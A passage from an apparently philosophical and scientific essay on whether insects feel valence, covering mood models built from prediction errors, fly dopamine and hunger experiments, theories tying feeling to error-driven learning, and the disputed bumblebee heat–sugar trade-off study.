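Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that mood in people depends on how recent rewards have differed from expectations. The simplest version is a running average of prediction errors. Write h for the average and b for a rate between 0 and 1. After each event:

h becomes h + b(error − h)

Good surprises raise h and bad ones lower it. When everything happens as expected, the error is 0 and h moves back towards 0.

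In this proposal, mood also changes how the animal values later rewards. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, put this into a learning model by replacing the reward r with a perceived reward:

perceived reward = r × f^m

Here m is tanh(h), which lies between −1 and 1, and f sets how strongly mood affects value. If f is 1, mood makes no difference, and if f is above 1, rewards seem larger in a good mood and smaller in a bad one. The prediction error is the perceived reward minus the predicted one.

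Eldar and colleagues use the example of an animal that feeds from many fruit trees. Good weather makes all the trees bear more fruit, but an animal that learns about each tree separately has to discover the increase at every tree. In the table, the animal expects 1 unit of fruit from each of five trees. The first four now give 2, and the fifth still gives 1. The learning rate for predictions is 0.5, b is 0.3 and f is 1.5.

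| Tree | Fruit | h before | Perceived fruit | Error | h after | New prediction for this tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.59 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.59 | 2.48 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.85 | 2.65 | 1.65 | 1.09 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 1.19 |

Without mood, the prediction for each of the first four trees would rise to 1.5. With mood, the prediction for the fourth tree gets closer to the true value of 2. But the earlier surprises also affect the fifth tree, which had nothing to do with them. It gives exactly what the animal expected but seems better, so the animal now expects too much from it.

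The learner has gained one stored number, a rate for updating it, and a way for that number to scale the reward signal. A fly might need slightly more, because in Bennett and colleagues' simplest model no cell receives both of the dopamine signals whose difference is the prediction error. To have a mood of this kind, the fly would need cells that combine the two signals and keep a trace of the result for minutes, which is a small addition even to a brain that small.

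The extra number can also make learning unstable. Eldar and Niv simulated a learner that received a reward of 10 on each of 500 trials. With f at 1, the prediction settled at 10 and mood returned to neutral. With f at 1.2, a good mood inflated the prediction, which led to disappointment and then a bad mood that lowered the prediction again. Mood and prediction kept swinging although the reward never changed. Eldar and Niv suggest something similar may happen in bipolar disorder.

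Unequal learning rates can produce a lasting mood without swings. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the learning rate is 0.4 after good surprises but 0.1 after bad ones. The prediction settles around 0.8, although the average outcome is 0.5. The average error is therefore −0.3, and h tends to stay negative for as long as the learning rates stay this way. Eldar and colleagues think this could contribute to depression. A learner that learns faster from bad surprises expects too little, so its mood is usually good.

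The mood model lets theories that identify valence with prediction error explain how a bad state can last while predictions are low, because the state is the stored average, h, and not the predictions. But someone in a good mood who suffers a small disappointment has a negative error and a positive h at the same moment. Defenders of these theories have to say whether the error or the average is the pleasantness, or accept that both contribute.

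### What people report about their moods

The evidence for the mood model comes from people, who can report how they feel. Eldar and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants gambled for money and repeatedly rated their happiness. The ratings depended on whether participants were doing better than expected, not on their total winnings. A smartphone version with 18,420 participants gave the same result.

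*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics of depression and anxiety* models happiness as a sum of recent prediction errors, expected values and guaranteed rewards, with the latest events counting most. Prediction errors had more influence than expected values. The model explained about 67% of the variation in happiness ratings in a laboratory group and 47% in a clinical group.

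Eldar and Niv tested whether mood also changes the value of later rewards. Their 56 participants learned which slot machines paid out 25 cents most often, then won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then learned about a new set of machines. On a scale from −5 to 5, the winners' mood rose by about 0.4 and the losers' fell by about 1. At the end, participants chose between machines from the first and second sets that paid out equally often.

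Among people who scored high on a questionnaire about unstable mood, winners of the draw preferred the machines they had seen after it, and losers preferred the ones they had seen before it. People with stable moods showed no such bias. The draw did not change people's estimates of how often each machine paid, which suggests that it changed how much a win seemed to be worth. Good and bad surprises moved mood in both groups, but mood clearly changed the value of rewards only in people with unstable moods.

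### Dopamine neurons that act at once

Flies can't report how they feel, so the evidence must come from their behaviour. A teaching signal can produce a state that affects many behaviours only if it can influence behaviour other than through a learned cue. Mohammad, Mai and colleagues looked for such a route in *Dopamine neurons that inform Drosophila olfactory memory have distinct, acute functions driving attraction and aversion* (2024). They bred flies in which red light made most types of reward dopamine neuron fire, lit half of a chamber with it, and recorded where the flies spent their time.

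In one experiment, the brightest light raised the flies' preference score by 0.79 compared with controls. Flies from a different genetic line, in which the light activated a smaller set of reward dopamine neurons, tended to avoid the brightest light.

The attraction did not depend on the circuit that stores odour memories. When Mohammad and colleagues used another light-sensitive protein to silence the Kenyon cells, learning from shock fell by 75% and flies no longer learned to like an odour paired with dopamine neuron activity. But flies with silenced Kenyon cells were still attracted to the light that activated their dopamine neurons.

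Dopamine was also only part of the cause. When Mohammad and colleagues reduced dopamine by several methods, the attraction fell by about 46% on average. Some of these neurons also carry the genes for releasing or making other transmitters. Reducing glutamate release cut the attraction by 48%, and reducing octopamine production cut it by 38%. Reducing all three at once left an effect of 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. If pleasantness is tied to dopamine itself, about half of this attraction would therefore have to be something other than pleasantness.

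The flies preferred the light mainly because they slowed down or stopped when they reached it, whereas activating output neurons mostly affected whether flies turned at the border. Slowing alone can produce a large preference score. A fly that walks half as fast in the light spends two thirds of its time there, for a score of 0.33. To reach 0.79 through speed alone, its average speed in the light, including stops, would have to be about 8.5 times lower. The flies' preference is behavioural valence in the sense used here, but it may partly reflect an urge to stop moving.

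It is also uncertain whether the effect is attraction or aversion. Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues activated the whole population of reward dopamine neurons and found immediate aversion, while Mohammad and colleagues found strong attraction using a genetic line that covers nearly all types. Differences in stimulation strength or test design might explain the conflicting results, but nobody has shown which.

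Mohammad and colleagues used light to silence a narrow group of reward dopamine neurons whose activation had attracted flies, and the flies then avoided the light. Silencing only affects neurons that are already active, so at least some of these neurons fire when there is no reward. A change in that background firing could in principle serve as a mood. But the researchers measured what the flies did while the light was on, not whether any change lasted after it went off.

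### Hunger and the recall of food memories

A lasting state such as hunger can control how an animal uses what it has learned. Flies that have learned to link an odour with sugar approach the odour readily when hungry but much less when fed. In 2009 Krashes and colleagues traced the effect to neuropeptide F, a signalling molecule related to one that promotes eating in mammals. When they stimulated the neurons that release it, fed flies approached the odour much as hungry flies do.

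Neuropeptide F acts through six dopamine neurons that supply one region of the mushroom body. When Krashes and colleagues blocked these neurons, fed flies showed the food memory, and when they stimulated them, hungry flies stopped showing it. The six include neurons that supply γ1pedc, so the same dopamine neurons can both drive learning about punishment and keep fed flies from acting on food memories. They may do this by firing in short bursts for one purpose and steadily for the other.

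Perisse and colleagues later found a matching effect in the γ1pedc output neuron, which responds more strongly to odours in hungry flies. Flies need this neuron's activity to show a memory of reward. Because it inhibits output neurons that promote avoidance, hunger makes approach more likely.

In Eldar and Niv's model, mood scales rewards as the animal learns from them. Hunger in these experiments instead scaled a stored prediction when the fly used it. The causes also differ, because hunger depends on food, and expecting to have none doesn't make a fly less hungry. These results therefore show a lasting state that acts through dopamine neurons, but not one that averages prediction errors.

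### A defensive state after repeated shadows

Gibson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral responses to a repetitive shadow stimulus*, looked for a state that resembles fear in flies. They repeatedly passed a paddle over flies in a closed arena to imitate a predator's shadow. The flies ran faster and hopped more as the number of shadows increased, and some froze. Thornquist, in *Can Flies Feel Fear* (2015), notes that the running and hopping continued for 10 to 20 seconds after the threat had gone, that few flies hopped, and that stronger threats increased movement by a fairly small amount.

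The researchers also tested hungry flies gathered on food. The shadows drove them off, and Thornquist reports that they were reluctant to return until nearly a minute had passed. Gibson and colleagues found that the flies stayed away longer after more shadows. A simple reflex would not explain this delay, because a reflex should end soon after the shadow does.

Gibson and colleagues reproduced the behaviour with a leaky integrator, a quantity that rises with each shadow and decays between shadows. Suppose each shadow adds 1, the total halves every five seconds, and flies return to food when it falls to 0.25. They return 10 seconds after a single shadow. Ten shadows a second apart bring the total to about 5.8, and the flies return about 23 seconds after the last one. If the ten shadows come 30 seconds apart, the total never rises much above 1.

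This is nearly the same calculation as in the mood model, where h also rises with each event and decays in between. Gibson and colleagues' integrator adds up the shadows themselves, but the mood model would add up only how much worse each shadow was than expected. If the flies in the example learned to expect shadows at a rate of 0.5, each shadow would add half as much as the one before. The total would peak at 1.4 after the third shadow and fall to 0.7 by the tenth, so under the mood model, flies should return to food sooner after ten shadows than after three.

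The flies stayed away longer after more shadows, which fits a raw threat signal better than an error signal. However, an error signal could produce the same pattern if flies learned only slowly to expect the shadows. Gibson and colleagues did not vary what the flies expected, so their results do not rule this out.

Other lasting changes in flies seem to follow threats or damage. *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons* reports that a mechanical threat makes flies briefly avoid an object they would otherwise ignore. This effect depends on neurons that release a different signalling molecule, tachykinin. The review *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* describes flies that lose their usual attraction to light, and sometimes come to avoid it, after experimenters clip or glue their wings. Damage to other organs doesn't cause this change. Dopamine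 and octopamine neurons both seem to contribute to it. A fly that can't fly is in more danger in the light, so the change makes sense as a response to the state of the body, whether or not the damage was a surprise.

### Rejected males and alcohol

In 2012 Shohat-Ophir and colleagues found that experience with one kind of reward can change how flies respond to another. Some male flies spent three one-hour sessions a day for four days with females that had already mated and so rejected them. Other males mated with receptive females. All the males could then drink plain food or food containing 15% alcohol. The rejected males preferred the alcohol more strongly than the mated males did.

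Mating raised the level of neuropeptide F in flies' brains, and a lack of mating lowered it. Activating the neuropeptide F system reduced the flies' preference for alcohol, and inhibiting it increased that preference. Activating the neurons was also rewarding in itself, and it kept alcohol from being rewarding.

As in the mood model, a stored quantity here reflects past experience and changes the value of an unrelated reward. But a good experience made the next reward less attractive, the opposite of what happens in the fruit tree example. In Eldar and Niv's model, this would mean an f below 1. The pattern looks more like a satisfied need than a good mood.

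An average of errors is also an unlikely explanation because the males would have learned to expect rejection. By the twelfth session, the error for a male with a learning rate of 0.5 would be less than a thousandth of its original size, and his h would have returned nearly to zero. Yet the males still drank more alcohol. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error would still be 31% of its original size, so this argument depends on evidence that males learn quickly to expect rejection. Shohat-Ophir and colleagues attributed the effect mainly to the lack of mating rather than to the rejection, which suggests a need.

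The release of neuropeptide F makes fed flies behave as if they were hungry, but its level is high in males that have recently mated. It therefore accompanies an unmet need for food but a satisfied need for sex, perhaps because different neurons release it in the two cases. This means it is not a general measure of how well things are going for the fly.

### Does any state in flies track prediction errors?

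None of these experiments shows that a lasting state in flies tracks prediction errors. They all changed how much food, threat or mating the flies experienced, and none kept that amount constant while changing what the flies expected. The bee experiments on judgement bias have the same limitation.

Huang and colleagues' recordings provide a little evidence about where the brain might store a running average of errors. Six rounds of pairing an odour with shocks should have lowered any such average, but they did not change how often the five types of punishment dopamine neuron fired spontaneously. The background firing of these neurons is therefore unlikely to hold the average, at least for shocks, although the researchers did not record from the reward dopamine neurons. Of the six types of output neuron they recorded, only the one in the α3 compartment fired more often spontaneously after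 training. That neuron also stores a long-lasting memory of the odour, and nobody has tested whether its extra firing affects how flies respond to anything else.

The shadow experiment could be adapted to test directly for errors. Experimenters could first teach flies that an odour comes ten seconds before a shadow, then present the odour without the shadow while the flies are feeding. A state that adds up threats, including learned ones, would rise at the odour and decay at its usual rate. A state that averages errors would also rise at the odour, but it would drop when the shadow failed to arrive, and the flies should start eating again soon afterwards.

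## Which parts would be enough for valence

Insects suggest an argument that felt valence needs very little machinery:

1. Insects have felt valence.
2. Learning from signed errors is what gives it to them.
3. So anything that learns from signed errors has felt valence.

The conclusion follows only if such learning is enough for valence by itself. It might give insects valence only with the help of other parts of their brains.

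The argument also runs backwards:

1. Some things that learn from signed errors, such as a spreadsheet that applies the delta rule, have no felt valence.
2. So learning from signed errors is not enough for felt valence.
3. So either insects have no felt valence, or something else in them contributes to it.

If the first argument's second claim means that such learning is enough by itself, both arguments are valid, and the choice between them depends on which claim a person finds hardest to give up. If insects have felt valence and error-driven learning is enough for it, the spreadsheet has feelings too, so the probability that the first two claims are both true can't be higher than the probability that the spreadsheet has feelings. Someone who gives the spreadsheet a 1% chance of feeling anything, and insects a 50% chance, can give the claim about learning at most a 2% chance, assuming insects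 do feel.

People disagreed in much the same way in the nineteenth century. Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) recount in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* that when Pflüger pulled a headless frog's paw, the frog hid it under its belly, and he concluded that feeling arises below the brain. Goltz argued in 1869 that an experimenter sees only movements, which cannot show that an animal feels anything.

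Insect brains are also not minimal, even though they are small. The Kenyon cells and output neurons of both mushroom bodies number about 4,100, or 3% of the neurons in the fly's wiring diagram. Felt valence, if flies have it, could depend on something in the other 97%. Insects do much more than link cues to rewards. Chittka and colleagues describe honeybees that could not learn to tell two camouflaged shapes apart, even after long training, until they had practised on plain versions. The practice apparently taught them what to look for, which suggests a form of attention.

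The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has suggested that insects may have sensory experience that feels neither good nor bad, while slugs and snails may have good and bad feelings without sensory experience. Veit, in *Towards a Comparative Study of Animal Consciousness* (2022), replies that feelings of good and bad came first in evolution, because they helped animals choose between actions, and that insects evaluate things in too many ways to lack them. Veit adds that hunger and thirst would count as felt valence even in an insect that felt no pain. If Godfrey-Smith is right, and insects learn from signed errors, they would be a counterexample even to the weaker error theory, on which errors only make experience pleasant or unpleasant in animals that are already conscious.

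### Signed error in the service of learning

Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, claims that valence and the signed error that drives learning are the same thing. On this view, an observer sees a system correcting itself, and the system feels the same process as good or bad. Berg excludes thermostats because a thermostat compares the temperature with a target but never changes its rule for switching on the heating. A simple learning program does change its rule, and Berg thinks it has a minimal kind of consciousness, comparable to the rudimentary sentience of simple organisms.

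One attraction of this view is that it gives feelings a function, which is to guide how an animal changes. It can also be tested. If engineers found the signed signal inside an AI system and reversed it, Berg expects the system to start learning to do worse and, at the same time, to reverse its reports of good and bad feelings.

On this view, the fly has felt valence if some part of it computes signed errors and learns from them. The fly's behaviour suggests that some part of it does, although the evidence from recordings of its dopamine neurons is mixed. The same condition would apply to the severed spinal cord.

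Berg's argument begins with what learning requires. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a learner is. The learner cannot work out from a loss of 0.3 alone which way to adjust its parameters, so it needs a gradient, which has a sign for each parameter. This is correct, but the signs in a gradient do not stand for good and bad.

Suppose a network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1, x₂ is −1 and both weights start at 0. The right answer is 1, but the output is 0. With half the squared error as the loss, this single mistake produces gradients of opposite sign, −1 for the first weight and +1 for the second, so training raises the first weight and lowers the second.

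The error, the right answer minus the output, also has a sign, but in this kind of training the sign shows only whether the output was too low or too high. A network that guesses a room's temperature 3 degrees too low has an error of +3, and one that guesses 3 degrees too high has an error of −3, but the two are equally accurate. A positive error means "better than expected" only when the learner is predicting reward. Every learner needs information about which way to change, but that information doesn't have to mean good or bad.

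Berg then asks why the sign must be felt and gives two answers. The first is that signed evaluation and felt valence have the same structure, since both are positive or negative, vary in strength and relate to a goal. They also play the same causal role, so Berg argues that the simplest explanation is that they are identical, as heat and molecular motion turned out to be.

The thermostat is a problem for this answer. Suppose two thermostats both register a room as 2 degrees too cold and turn on the heater, but the second also uses the error to decide how early to start tomorrow. On Berg's account only the second feels anything, although the error is the same in both, so the feeling must be the error together with its use in learning. This position is coherent, but a shared structure can't be the reason to hold it, because the first thermostat's error has that structure too.

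Berg's second answer is that nobody can coherently describe signed evaluation that involves no feeling. On this view, a system that registers an outcome as bad, represents it as moving away from what it wants and learns to avoid it fits the description of negative valence. But this argument depends heavily on words such as "bad" and "wants". We can describe the spreadsheet's third trial without them: the cell held −0.75, the input was −1, and the cell changed to −0.875. Someone who already identifies signed error with feeling will find "signed error without feeling" as incoherent as "molecular motion without heat", but that gives nobody else a reason to accept the identity.

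### Goals, expectations and placebos

The fully expected painful injection is hard for prediction-error theories to explain, and Berg addresses a similar case. An agent that expects a large penalty and receives it has almost no prediction error, but Berg says it is still in a bad state because the outcome thwarts its goal. On this view, valence depends on how the outcome compares with the agent's goal rather than with its expectation.

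| Case | Goal | Expected | Received | Received minus expected | Received minus goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall | 1 | 1 | 10 | +9 | +9 |
| Expected penalty | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Penalty milder than expected | 0 | −5 | −2 | +3 | −2 |

The last column gives a sensible answer for the injection, but when the goal is 0, its value is just the raw reinforcement signal. Berg gives the temporal-difference error as the error in reinforcement learning, and that error subtracts the expectation instead of the goal. It is 0 for the expected penalty, so the learner changes nothing. Berg also says that there is no feeling without learning, and so has to give up either the claim that the expected penalty feels bad or the claim that the feeling is the signal that drives learning.

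A brain could learn from both prediction errors and raw reinforcement signals. In Terao and colleagues' model of the cricket, for example, a prediction error trains some synapses and the raw water signal trains others. Such a brain would contain two candidates for valence, and they would have opposite signs when a penalty is milder than expected, because the prediction error would be positive and the raw signal negative.

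Berg suggests that placebo experiments are perhaps the cleanest evidence for the identity of valence and prediction error. In one experiment, Bingel and colleagues kept both the heat on people's skin and the dose of a painkiller constant. The painkiller's benefit doubled when people expected it to help and disappeared when they had a negative expectation. Expectations clearly change pain, but in the opposite direction from what a simple prediction error would imply. Suppose the heat is worth −5. Someone who expects −2 gets an error of −3, while someone who expects −8 gets an error of +3, so the person who expected relief should feel worse. In the experiment, people who expected relief felt better.

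Berg says that placebo expectations set the reference point against which the brain judges incoming signals. That doesn't explain why placebos relieve pain, because a signal of −5 is worse relative to an expected −2 than to an expected −8. Expectations might instead alter the pain signal before the brain evaluates it. Berg cites a finding that fits this explanation: expecting harm amplifies pain processing as far down as the spinal cord. The experiments would then be compatible with the identity but not evidence for it.

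Dopamine evidence from other animals raises a similar difficulty. When experimenters deplete animals' dopamine, the animals stop working for rewards but still show most of their usual signs of enjoying them. Berg takes wanting and liking to be two kinds of evaluation, each with its own feeling, but leaves open whether liking involves a comparison with a goal. If liking involves no such comparison, the theory leaves out the pleasure of eating something sweet, which is one of the clearest cases of felt valence.

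### Learning without awareness in people

Studies of people can test more directly whether signed errors are always felt, because people can say what they feel. Psychologists have studied learning without awareness for decades, but Berg does not discuss it.

The best-known experiments on whether learning requires awareness train people to blink at a sound. While volunteers watched a silent film, Clark and Squire (1998) played a tone and then blew a puff of air at the eye. Afterwards they asked the volunteers what they had noticed. When the tone was still sounding as the puff arrived, volunteers who had not noticed that the tone predicted the puff learned to blink at the tone just as well as those who had. When a short silence separated the tone from the puff, only those who had noticed this learned to blink at the tone.

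This result is weaker evidence against Berg's view than it may seem, because the volunteers felt the unpleasant puff even though they were unaware of its connection to the tone. An animal could therefore learn from a felt signal without knowing what it was learning. The same reply applies to a case Veit mentions, in which someone dislikes a food but can't connect the dislike to a bad experience with it. It also weakens Rethink Priorities' use of unaware conditioning as a reason to doubt that conditioning indicates valence.

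Experiments with hidden cues have the same limitation. In 2008 Pessiglione and colleagues reported that people could learn which symbols came before winning or losing money even when the symbols flashed too briefly to see, but the participants saw whether they had won or lost. In 2021 Skora and colleagues reported no such learning when people were unaware of the cues, so the original effect is in doubt.

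A better test would involve a signed error that changes behaviour while the person feels nothing bad. Mazzoni and Krakauer came close to this in 2006. Participants moved a cursor to targets on a screen. The experimenters then rotated the cursor's path by 45 degrees and told participants how to cancel the rotation by aiming at a neighbouring target. This worked at first, but over the following trials their movements drifted and the cursor began to miss. Some part of the brain was correcting the difference between where they aimed and where the cursor went, although they had chosen that difference and it had let them hit the target.

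The error in this experiment has a direction and drives learning, but it doesn't correspond to anything the participants had reason to be displeased about. Berg could say that the part of the brain making the correction has its own goal and its own feelings, which the person can't report. A defender of error theories can say the same about the severed spinal cord, and it is just as hard to refute. Berg could instead require the error to relate to the whole person's goals. This would exclude the drift, but those goals would then be part of what is sufficient for valence, and a fly's compartments would need some connection to the goals of the whole fly.

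The drift does not settle the question either, because the brain could contain an unpleasant state even when people report no displeasure. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, note that researchers have no reliable way to separate conscious from unconscious affect and disagree about whether unconscious affect is possible. But Brown and Birch treat some brain processes that combine information, such as the cerebellum's control of posture, as unconscious. If corrections to aim are unconscious too, people have many signed errors that drive learning without being felt.

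### Open-ended learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka make a more demanding proposal in *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019). They argue that the capacity for "unlimited associative learning" marks the evolutionary transition to consciousness. An animal with this capacity can learn about new combinations of features or actions, link events separated in time, build new learning on old, and change the value of something it has already learned about.

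Ginsburg and Jablonka call unlimited associative learning a marker of consciousness because they don't think the learning itself is the feeling. To learn in this open-ended way, an animal must bind features into objects, attend to some things over others, hold information over time, evaluate flexibly and distinguish its own movements from changes in the world. They think these abilities working together are enough for minimal consciousness. The idea of a marker comes from research on the origin of life, where the theorist Tibor Gánti used open-ended heredity as a sign that a system had all the capacities of a living thing.

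This proposal holds that insects get valence from a larger set of abilities than error-driven learning alone. It also gives a reason to exclude the spreadsheet, which learns from errors but can't do any of the harder kinds of learning. The proposal's main weakness is the inference from these abilities to feeling. Machines might learn in open-ended ways by different means, so such learning may be reliable evidence of feeling only in animals whose brains evolved to do it as ours did.

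Flies pass some of the tests. They show second-order conditioning, so they can build new learning on old, and hunger changes how readily they act on a memory of sugar. Because inhibition changes which Kenyon cells respond when odours mix, flies could also learn a mixture as a cue distinct from its component odours. It is less clear whether they combine these abilities flexibly enough, and Ginsburg and Jablonka credit only some arthropods with them. The single-odour learner with a dozen cells would fail, as would the γ1pedc compartment alone.

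Chittka and colleagues also write that associative learning, at least in its basic form, falls "significantly short" of what we would need to diagnose consciousness. Over a century ago, the physiologist Albrecht Bethe thought that memory would be evidence of consciousness in insects but denied that they had memory. The psychiatrist Auguste Forel collected evidence that they did, but he also thought that associative memory was not enough to show consciousness.

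The qualification "in its basic form" leaves room for Ginsburg and Jablonka's proposal. Chittka and colleagues think it increasingly probable, though not certain, that insects might have some form of experience, but they base this on several kinds of behaviour taken together. Besides the honeybees' attention and the bee mood tests, they cite bumblebees that, after simulated attacks by crab spiders, inspected safe flowers and then rejected them, as if they had imagined a spider there.

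The same writers don't treat learned helplessness alone as evidence of feeling, since it can occur without a brain. They note that antidepressants relieve it in some intact insects but probably would not in an animal whose brain is disconnected. That prediction is worth testing, but relief in intact insects would not clearly show feeling, because blocking opioid receptors temporarily removes the deficit even in cords severed from the brain.

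Even if possible feelings form a spectrum, that spectrum might not begin with learning. On Chittka and colleagues' approach, the fly's ability to learn from shocks only slightly raises the probability that it feels valence. Evidence that an internal state outlasts the shock and affects other behaviour raises that probability more.

### A model of the moving body

In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue that to have any experience at all, an animal needs an integrated, constantly updated model of its own body moving through its surroundings. In vertebrates, they locate this model in the midbrain, a region below the cortex. Some insect brain structures seem to do the same job, including the central complex, which helps insects keep track of their heading.

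A moving animal needs such a model because each movement changes what reaches its senses, and it has to tell which changes it caused. It also has to relate its needs to where things are, since a thirsty fly gains little from knowing that water is good unless it knows which way to turn. This is the best argument for the view. The view also distinguishes the intact fly from headless insects and severed spinal cords on grounds other than how many behaviours a teaching signal can change. Barron and Klein deny that roundworms have such a model, although roundworms learn.

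On this view the fly is probably conscious, but the model of the body does not explain why any of the fly's experiences feel good or bad. Something must add value to the model, and the mushroom body could supply some of that value. Learning would be unnecessary, because a fly that could no longer change its synapses would still have a body, a location and inborn likes and dislikes, so it could still have felt valence.

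Key and colleagues dispute the claim about the midbrain. They point out that damage to particular parts of the cortex, such as shrapnel wounds in Second World War soldiers, removes particular feelings, and that electrical stimulation of the cortex in awake patients supports its role in experience. They ask what kind of computation the cortex performs, and propose that feeling requires several levels of circuits that predict the brain's own processing of sensory signals, but they don't conclude that an animal must have a cortex. They argue that flies do not feel pain because the parts of the fly brain that process harmful stimuli lack the connections for these circuits.

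If they are right, the argument from insects fails at its first step. However, their conclusion depends on the claim that feeling requires this particular kind of circuit, and few theories of consciousness make exactly that claim. They acknowledge that their model may be deficient and that knowledge of the insect brain may be incomplete. They wrote before the wiring diagram of a whole adult fly brain appeared in 2024, so researchers can now search for the missing connections more thoroughly.

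### A representation of value that guides choice

In *Valence and Value* (2018), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that valence is a representation of value. On this view, when an injection hurts, the brain represents what is happening as bad, much as vision represents a ball as round. This representation needs no words or concepts, and it directly motivates the person. It also puts different values on a common scale, which lets the person compare the pain of the injection with the benefit of the vaccine.

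This view handles the expected injection more easily than an error theory, because a bad event stays bad when someone expects it. It can also give a single account of pains, pleasures and moods. Learning matters because it can correct the representation, but an animal born with all its likes and dislikes could still have valence even if it never learned anything.

The balance between the fly's approach and avoidance output neurons guides its choices and is a good candidate for a representation of value. Carruthers's view would locate valence in this balance, not in the dopamine neurons that change it. But the account is mainly about what valence is, and a separate theory is needed to explain when a representation of value is conscious, so on that reading the fly may have valence without feeling it.

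The idea of a common currency is also open to doubt. Brown argued in an earlier commentary on crustaceans that pain may capture attention and shut out competing needs, which would make comparison harder. Brown and Birch cite experiments in which pain made people worse at telling high tones from low ones, and evidence that people in pain take more risks and prefer immediate rewards to later ones. They reply that pain might interfere with careful reasoning but still support a faster and probably older way of choosing, in which the stronger feeling determines the choice.

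### When a trade-off is evidence of feeling

Animals that weigh a reward against a harm seem to need something like Carruthers's common currency. Hermit crabs, for example, tolerate a stronger electric shock before leaving their shell if they like the shell or can smell a predator outside. Several lists of possible signs of pain include such choices, which are called motivational trade-offs.

Brown and Birch explain why a trade-off alone is weak evidence. A roundworm will cross a harmful barrier of copper or fructose to reach an odour that usually signals food. It is more likely to cross when the odour is stronger, the barrier weaker or the worm hungrier. In some cases, the decision needs only three neurons: one that senses the attraction, one that senses the threat, and one that receives signals from both. The signals for going forward and turning back simply add up, and nothing in the circuit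 seems to represent the food or the barrier as an object in the world.

They list seven ways an animal might produce a trade-off. Feeling contributes to four of them:

- The animal deliberates consciously.
- It feels several things at once, and the stronger feelings win.
- One feeling captures its attention and drives what it does.
- It follows habits that earlier feelings have shaped.

In the other three, unconscious states compete with one another, an unfelt reward signal has shaped the animal's habits, or the animal follows a fixed, evolved rule. The wasps that lay eggs in caterpillars may use an evolved rule like this, since some species decide when to leave a patch based on how many hosts they have met there.

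The bumblebee experiment is a good test of these distinctions. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), Gibbons, Versace and colleagues let 41 bees choose among four feeders. Two held a 40% sugar solution. The other two were a different colour and held a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% solution, depending on the group. All four started at room temperature. After a break, the researchers heated the first pair to 55°C.

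When every feeder held a 40% solution, the bees took half of their feeds at two of the feeders before those two were heated and 30% afterwards. When the unheated feeders held a weaker solution, the bees fed at the heated ones more often. Bees can't detect the concentration of unscented sugar solution without tasting it, so they must have learned to choose by colour or position. By the end, they also landed without feeding only 1.09 times per bout, compared with 2.45 at the start.

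Brown and Birch name features that make a trade-off stronger evidence of feeling. They judge that bees have some of these features and roundworms have none. The table applies these features to the experiment.

| Feature | Evidence from the bumblebees |
|---|---|
| Values attach to things in the world, not only to immediate sensations | Yes, because bees chose feeders before tasting or touching them |
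| The animal combines several senses, or information over time | Yes, because it combined heat, taste and colour or position |
| The choice interacts with attention and memory | Memory yes, attention not tested |
| A fast central response takes over as the harm gets stronger | Not tested, because the experiment used one harmful temperature |

Gibbons and colleagues later tested bees with water in unheated feeders and found that they kept roughly the preferences they had learned. Brown and Birch count this in the bees' favour, but the test used only ten bees, too few to show that the preferences were the same.

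### Did the bees change what heat was worth?

A bee that always gives heat the same weight would also appear to make a trade-off. The fall from 50% to 30% lowers the log-odds of choosing a feeder (the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it) by about 0.85. Suppose weaker sugar in the alternative feeders raises the log-odds for the 40% feeders to 2 when nothing is hot, so that the bee chooses them 88% of the time. Heat then lowers the log-odds to 1.15, and the bee chooses them 76% of the time. The heat reduces its choices by 12 percentage points instead of 20, although the weight it gives to heat has not changed.

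Showing that how strongly heat deters the bees depends on the alternatives requires a statistical interaction, in which heat's effect on the log-odds of a choice changes with the sugar on offer. Gibbons and colleagues reported such an interaction (p = 0.039). In *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees*, Read and Nityananda (2026) built a signal detection model of the choice, reanalysed the data and found no support for the original conclusions.

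Gibbons and colleagues corrected the figure to p = 0.033 and defended their analysis in a 2026 reply, *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees*. The disagreement is mainly about whether the model should allow heat to affect some bees more than others. Their model does, and they show that it fits much better than the one their critics prefer. With this model, the interaction also remains significant when they restore the nine bees they had excluded (p = 0.037) or remove one influential bee (p = 0.041). Read and Nityananda have since maintained their conclusion in *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception* (2026), without collecting new data.

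Allowing bees to differ seems right, given how much their responses to heat varied. But p-values between 0.03 and 0.05 from a few dozen bees are modest support for a claim on which so much of the argument depends. Practice could also explain the result, because every bee met the unheated feeders before the heated ones. If experience made the bees better at choosing the sweeter feeder, sugar would have affected their choices more in the heated stage. This would look like the reported interaction even if heat always deterred the bees equally. The fall in landings without feeding shows that the bees did improve with practice. Heating the feeders first for half of the bees would test this explanation.

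If the interaction is real, it would make the simplest additive mechanism unlikely, and the learned colours already rule out a wholly fixed rule. But a bee whose habits were shaped by felt rewards would land on the same feeders as one whose habits were shaped by an unfelt reward signal, so the trade-off can't show whether the teaching signal is felt.

Brown and Birch suggest testing whether a bee needs more sugar to stay on a hot feeder than to choose it from memory, which could distinguish some of the other mechanisms. If it does, that would suggest that heat affects the bee's current state in a way that remembered heat does not, for example by capturing its attention. A bee that relied only on stored habits should need the same amount of sugar in both situations.

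## Small artificial learners built on the fly's plan

Researchers have to infer from behaviour and recordings whether a living fly's dopamine neurons subtract what the fly expected. In a simulated fly, a programmer chose the teaching signal, so it is easier to check for each simulation whether the dopamine signal depends on what the model predicts.

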